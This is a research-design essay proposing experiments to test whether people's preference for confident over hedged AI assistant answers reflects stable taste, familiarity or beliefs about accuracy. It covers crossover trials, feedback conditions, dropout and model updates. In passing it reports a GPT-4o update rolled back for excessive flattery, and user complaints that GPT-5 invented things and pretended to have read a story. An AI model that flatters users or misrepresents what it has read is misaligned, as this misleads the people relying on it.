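No published study appears to have randomly assigned people to weeks of confident or hedged answers and then measured which they preferred. The closest is *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a single-session experiment in which 270 people made 40 predictions about strangers' incomes alone, 40 with an AI that displayed its confidence, and 40 alone again. People's confidence in their own decisions moved towards the AI's and stayed closer to it after the AI had gone. Telling people whether each decision was right weakened the effect. The researchers measured how sure people were of themselves, but not which kind of AI they would choose.

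A study of warm and cold assistants offers a template for a longer trial. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of five versions, which ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They made the versions by adding or subtracting a fixed pattern in the model's internal activations, which let them precisely control how warm or cold each one was.

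After the first conversation, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points because ratings of the warm versions had fallen and ratings of the cold ones had risen. A single-session study would have greatly overstated people's preference for warmth across the month. The fall in the warm versions' ratings also shows that exposure can make a style less appealing, so a trial of confident wording has to allow for a negative *g*.

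In a trial of confidence, participants would first choose between matched pairs of replies, with instructions that don't mention uncertainty. The researchers would then randomly assign them to an assistant that states 90% of its answers plainly or one that states 30% plainly and hedges the rest. After four weeks of about ten questions a day, participants would repeat the choices. The groups would then swap assistants for another four weeks and choose again. This crossover design would let the researchers compare each person's choices with their own earlier ones.

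Under the familiarity values in the first table, the group that started with the hedging assistant would go from 65% to 50% and back to 65%. The other group would stay at 65% for the first four weeks and then fall to 50%. Under the stable-taste values, both groups would stay at 65% throughout. If the first assistant's effect lasted into the second phase, it would distort that phase's results, so the trial should be large enough to give a clear answer from the first phase alone.

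Both assistants must give the same answers. One model could write every answer as a plain statement, and a program could then add hedges to a random selection. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) used a similar method. It substituted words to make both correct and incorrect explanations sound hedged, neutral or confident, and checked that the versions didn't differ in features such as length. But its neutral versions contained words such as "likely" and "suggests", which many readers would take as hedges. A trial of preference needs plain statements as the middle version. It could also include an assistant that uses boosters, to separate a liking for certainty from a dislike of hedges.

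The main outcome would be blind choices between new pairs of replies. Participants should also choose which of the two assistants to keep, with the assistants unlabelled and in random order, as in Ibrahim and colleagues' comparison of agreeable and challenging assistants. Testing both familiar and unfamiliar topics would show whether the effect carries over to unfamiliar topics, since the month-long study by Shi and colleagues found changes mainly for the kind of conversation people had practised.

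Participants have to choose actively, because continued use is a poor measure of preference. In another part of the search-engine experiment, Allcott and colleagues paid Google users to make Bing their default for two days. Two months later, 46% of those who had done so were still using Bing. When asked why, 38% of those who stayed said they preferred it, while 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or hadn't bothered.

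A final test a month or more after the trial would show whether any change lasts after people return to ordinary assistants. It would also give them time to act on what they had read. In a two-week study with eight participants, *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) found that people revised their opinions of replies after running the code, cooking the recipe or following part of the travel plan.

The main weakness of the design is that habits may change too slowly. The calculation of 180 people per group assumed that four weeks could bring *E* down to 0.3, which is true only if people's sense of what is normal depends on the past few weeks. Suppose it depends on everything they have read from assistants. Someone who has read 3,000 replies, 90% of them confident, then reads 280 from the hedging assistant. The overall share falls only to

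$$E = \frac{0.9 \times 3000 + 0.3 \times 280}{3280} \approx 0.85.$$

With *g* = 1, the choice rate would drop from 65% to 64%, and the researchers would need about 26,000 people per group to detect that drop. So a null result after four weeks would be evidence against a fast habit but hardly any evidence against a slow one. Testing people every week would help, because a slow habit should produce a small but steady drift.

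### Repetition without meaning

If exposure does change people's choices, the cause could be repetition alone or something about what hedges mean. A cue with no meaning would help separate these two explanations. Researchers could put a thin blue or green border around every answer, with the color assigned at random to each participant and unrelated to wording or accuracy. At the end, participants would choose between replies that differ only in border color.

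If mere exposure affects preference, people should come to prefer the border they have seen for weeks. Suppose exposure raises the choice of the familiar border by 4 percentage points and the choice of the familiar wording by 15. Repetition could then plausibly explain about a quarter of the effect on wording. The rest would need another explanation, such as a belief about how assistants ought to sound. If exposure to the border had no effect, such a belief would become a more likely explanation for the preference in wording.

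The comparison is imperfect because people have to read a hedge to understand the answer, so they notice it more than a border, which they can ignore. A meaningless opening phrase, such as "Here is the answer" or "This is the answer", would be a closer match to the hedge. People can still read meaning into a cue, for instance by treating the familiar one as the sign of a brand they know, so the researchers should ask participants afterwards what they thought it meant.

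### Exposure with and without feedback

Even when hedging is unrelated to accuracy, exposure to hedges could change people's choices by changing what they believe about accuracy. Suppose participants initially think that confident replies are right 20 percentage points more often. The trial assistant hedges at random, so its hedged answers are right as often as its plain ones. If people notice this, *B* falls to zero, and under the inference values in the first table, their choice of confident replies falls from 65% to 50%. The familiarity values predict the same drop for a different reason.

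To separate stable preference from familiarity, researchers can vary feedback as well as exposure. Only half the people with each assistant would learn after every question whether the answer was right. The design by Jones and colleagues is a useful model, because without feedback their participants didn't learn to rely less on an assistant that was always wrong. The researchers also used early questions that people had answered with high confidence, so that the feedback would make more of an impression.

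| Exposure and feedback | Stable taste | Familiarity | Inference about accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly confident, no feedback | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Mostly hedged, no feedback | 65% | 50% | 65% |
| Mostly confident, with feedback | 65% | 65% | 50% |
| Mostly hedged, with feedback | 65% | 50% | 50% |

Real results would probably fall between these columns, and the design could then estimate all three terms. Suppose people choose the confident reply 65% of the time in the first row, 58% in the second and 57% in the third. The drop between the first two rows gives *g* ≈ 0.49, and the drop between the first and third gives *dB* ≈ 0.34. Someone who was used to an even mix of wording and did not believe that confident replies are more accurate would then choose the confident one about 52% of the time, so stable taste would account for very little of today's 65%.

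The weakness here is that feedback may not teach people enough. Suppose both plain and hedged answers are right 80% of the time, but people start by expecting 90% for plain answers and 70% for hedged ones, and give each expectation the weight of ten answers. After seeing the results for ten answers of each kind, an ideal learner would expect 85% and 75%, so *B* would fall only from 0.2 to 0.1. After 100 of each, it would be about 0.02. Many people also learn more slowly than this, as Biswas and colleagues found. The researchers should therefore ask participants how often they think each kind of answer is right, but only after the final choices, to avoid revealing the purpose.

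Participants would also learn at different speeds, because someone with the mostly confident assistant would see only about one hedged answer a day, or 28 in four weeks. Extra practice questions with equal numbers of hedged and plain answers could reduce this difference, but they would also make the two groups' exposure more alike.

### First-time users

People who have never used an assistant seem like ideal participants, because they haven't yet grown used to how one answers. Researchers could test their preferences before their first conversation, randomly assign them a confident or a hedging assistant, and test them again over the following months. If familiarity matters, the two groups' preferences should start out similar and then diverge.

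Exposure may also matter most in the first months. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) found in chat logs that people vary how they word requests at first and then settle into a pattern. If their expectations about an assistant's wording settle too, a trial with experienced users could come too late to change them.

A simple comparison between newcomers and experienced users would be much weaker, because the two groups differ in more than exposure and the effect of exposure could be hard to detect. If having no exposure works like being used to an even mix of wording (*E* = 0.5), newcomers would be at 55% under the familiarity values and everyone else at 65%. Detecting that difference would take about 410 people per group. Most newcomers will also have read AI summaries in search results, so the researchers should ask about those as well as chatbots.

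### Updates and people who switch

Companies change what people are used to whenever they replace a model. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days before GPT-5 replaced it in August 2025. OpenAI restored access to GPT-4o after users objected. Earlier that year, the company had rolled back an update that made GPT-4o too flattering. Rollbacks are especially useful to researchers because if users' preferences change with an update and change back when it is reversed, the change is unlikely to be part of a longer trend.

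Some updates change how confident an assistant sounds, as Findeis and colleagues found with GPT-5.1 Chat. Researchers could ask a panel of users to choose between matched replies every week, before and after such an update, to see whether their preferences moved in the same direction. Users of an assistant that hadn't changed could be the comparison group. If the company released the update to randomly chosen users first, the study would be a true experiment.

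An update changes many things at once. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) paraphrases Reddit posts complaining that GPT-5 invented things, lost depth and pretended to have read a story, and others complaining about slow access to new features. *Mutual Wanting in Human–AI Interaction* (2025) found that the tone of users' comments became slightly more negative after GPT-5's release and that complaints about performance and safety rose. None of this shows how users felt about confident wording. To learn that, researchers would need to start collecting the matched choices before the update. They should also save the old model's replies, since OpenAI never offered a dated copy of the last version of GPT-4o.

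People who change assistants resemble the shoppers who moved to another state. Researchers could give the same choices to people who recently switched and to long-term users of each assistant. If the old assistant's long-term users choose confident replies 70% of the time, the new one's 50%, and people who switched a month ago 62%, then 60% of the gap remains. Researchers could repeat the test later to measure how fast it closes.

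The best people to study are those who switched assistants for reasons unrelated to how the assistant sounds. VKTR reports that 1.5 million people moved from ChatGPT to Claude after OpenAI took a Pentagon contract that Anthropic had walked away from. Andrews (2026) also attributes the migration to trust and governance rather than model performance in *Why Are Millions of Users Leaving ChatGPT for Claude?* But people who switch on principle may also differ from other users in how they feel about cautious answers, so researchers would ideally have tested them before they left.

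This move may not have changed people's exposure much either. In the comparison by Findeis and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.3 Chat scored closer to each other than to Google's models, so moves to or from Gemini would give a larger contrast. Switching models can also disrupt habits for a while. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* reports that when 246 people in the WildChat logs switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the wording of their requests became about as varied as a new user's. Choices made in the first days after a switch may therefore reflect experimentation more than stable preference.

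### What each explanation predicts

The designs are more informative together than separately, because each explanation predicts a different pattern of results across them.

| Test | Stable taste | Familiarity | Inference about accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks of hedged answers without feedback | No change | Choice of confident replies falls | No change |
| Return to a confident assistant | No change | It rises again | No change |
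| Weeks with a meaningless cue | No effect | People prefer the familiar cue, if repetition is the cause | No effect |
| Feedback showing that hedged answers are equally accurate | Confident replies keep their advantage | Little change | The advantage disappears |
| First-time users | Full preference from the first day | Weaker at first, then follows the assistant they get | Depends on what they already believe about confident speakers |
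| An update that adds hedges | Dislike lasts | Dislike fades with use | Dislike fades if plain answers prove no more accurate |
| Switching to a more cautious assistant | Old preference stays | Gradual drift towards the new assistant's regular users | Drift only if beliefs about accuracy change |
| Same people tested a year later | Similar choices, even if their assistants have changed | Choices follow the change in assistants | Choices follow the record they have seen |

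Showing that a preference is stable requires positive evidence, because a failed experiment would also find no change. A trial that found no effect of exposure would be convincing only if participants had noticed the difference between the assistants and the confidence interval was narrow. Lasting differences between people would be further evidence. *Why Bother Me Again?* describes a scale by Ratcliff and Wicke (2023) that measures how much people want to hear about uncertainty. If scores from before the trial predicted people's choices equally well after weeks with either assistant, that would suggest a stable preference.

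### Demand effects and dropout

People who notice that their assistant hedges constantly may guess what the study is about and choose what they think the researchers want. This demand effect would mostly influence people given the hedging assistant, because one that sounds like every other assistant gives no such clue. Varying irrelevant features, such as greetings and coloured borders, would make the purpose harder to spot. The researchers could also tell one small group that they expect people to like hedges and another that they expect the opposite. The difference between these groups' choices would show how easily the researchers' expectations sway the results.

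Preferences are harder to fake when choices have real consequences. Kirk and colleagues let participants spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot at the end of the study, and 44% did. People were twice as likely to do so after a month of conversations as after a single one, although the researchers hadn't randomly assigned them to the two studies. In a trial of confidence, the assistant a participant chose could answer their next 50 questions, so anyone who chose one just to please the researchers would have to use an assistant they didn't prefer.

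Dropout is a more serious problem because it can look the same as a familiarity effect. Suppose stable taste fully explains the preference, and 65 of every 100 people with the hedging assistant would choose confident replies. If 30 of those 65 find the hedges annoying and quit, 35 of the remaining 70 will choose confident replies, which is the same 50% that the familiarity values predict. The researchers should pay people who quit to take the final test, and report how the result would change under different assumptions about those they can't reach.

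Completion rates vary widely between studies. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, 89% of participants finished. At that rate, researchers would need to recruit about 200 people per group to get 180 complete results. At the completion rate in the study by Shi and colleagues, they would need about 470 per group.

Participants will also keep using other assistants. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* describes people switching between assistants by task, with 60% of AI users turning to ChatGPT for shopping and 57% to Gemini. If the hedging assistant supplies only half of what someone reads and the rest is 90% confident, *E* falls to 0.6 instead of 0.3. The familiarity values then predict 58%, and the trial would need about 740 people per group. Logging all of a participant's AI use would solve the problem but raise privacy concerns. Asking people to use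 only the trial assistant would be simpler, but more of them might quit.

### Hedges that carry real information

Placing hedges at random makes their effect easier to isolate, but it also makes the assistant unrealistic. A useful assistant hedges when it is likely to be wrong, so people should trust its hedged answers less. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* found that when researchers placed hedges only on an AI partner's wrong messages, people's estimates of how likely those messages were to be correct fell by 17 points. In the model, this drop is a change in *B* and should not be counted as a distaste for hedging.

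When hedges are accurate, a user's preference between replies can also differ from their preference between assistants. Suppose an assistant's plain answers are right 95% of the time and its hedged ones 60%. A user who has learned this will prefer a plain answer because it is more likely to be true, but may still prefer this assistant to one that states everything plainly, because its hedges show which answers to check. A study that recorded only choices between replies would miss the preference for the assistant that hedges.

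A third group could use an assistant with accurate hedges and receive feedback. If they came to prefer that assistant, developers would have a reason to offer it even if people dislike hedges at first. The trial should use harmless subjects such as trivia, because random hedges and missing warnings could mislead someone with a medical question.

### A lifetime of human speech

The model includes only replies from assistants, but adults may have learned from decades of human speech that hesitation suggests ignorance. A month with a hedging assistant is unlikely to undo that learning, so it would appear in the trial as a high *a*. The trial could show that the preference doesn't depend on assistants, but not that it is inborn.

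Running the same trial in Japanese and German could test whether people partly learned their stable preference for confident replies from the speech around them. Terranova and colleagues note that Japanese speakers use hedges to avoid sounding too assertive, while speakers of German, Mandarin and Hindi tend to use more boosters. A weaker stable preference in Japanese than in German would suggest that people had partly learned it this way.

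Japanese and German speakers differ in much more than how they hedge, so bilingual people would make a better test. Researchers could randomly assign the language in which each person reads the replies. A difference between languages would then come from the norms people associate with each language, not from differences between the people. The experiment would also need careful translation, because a phrase that expresses real doubt in German may be ordinary politeness in Japanese.
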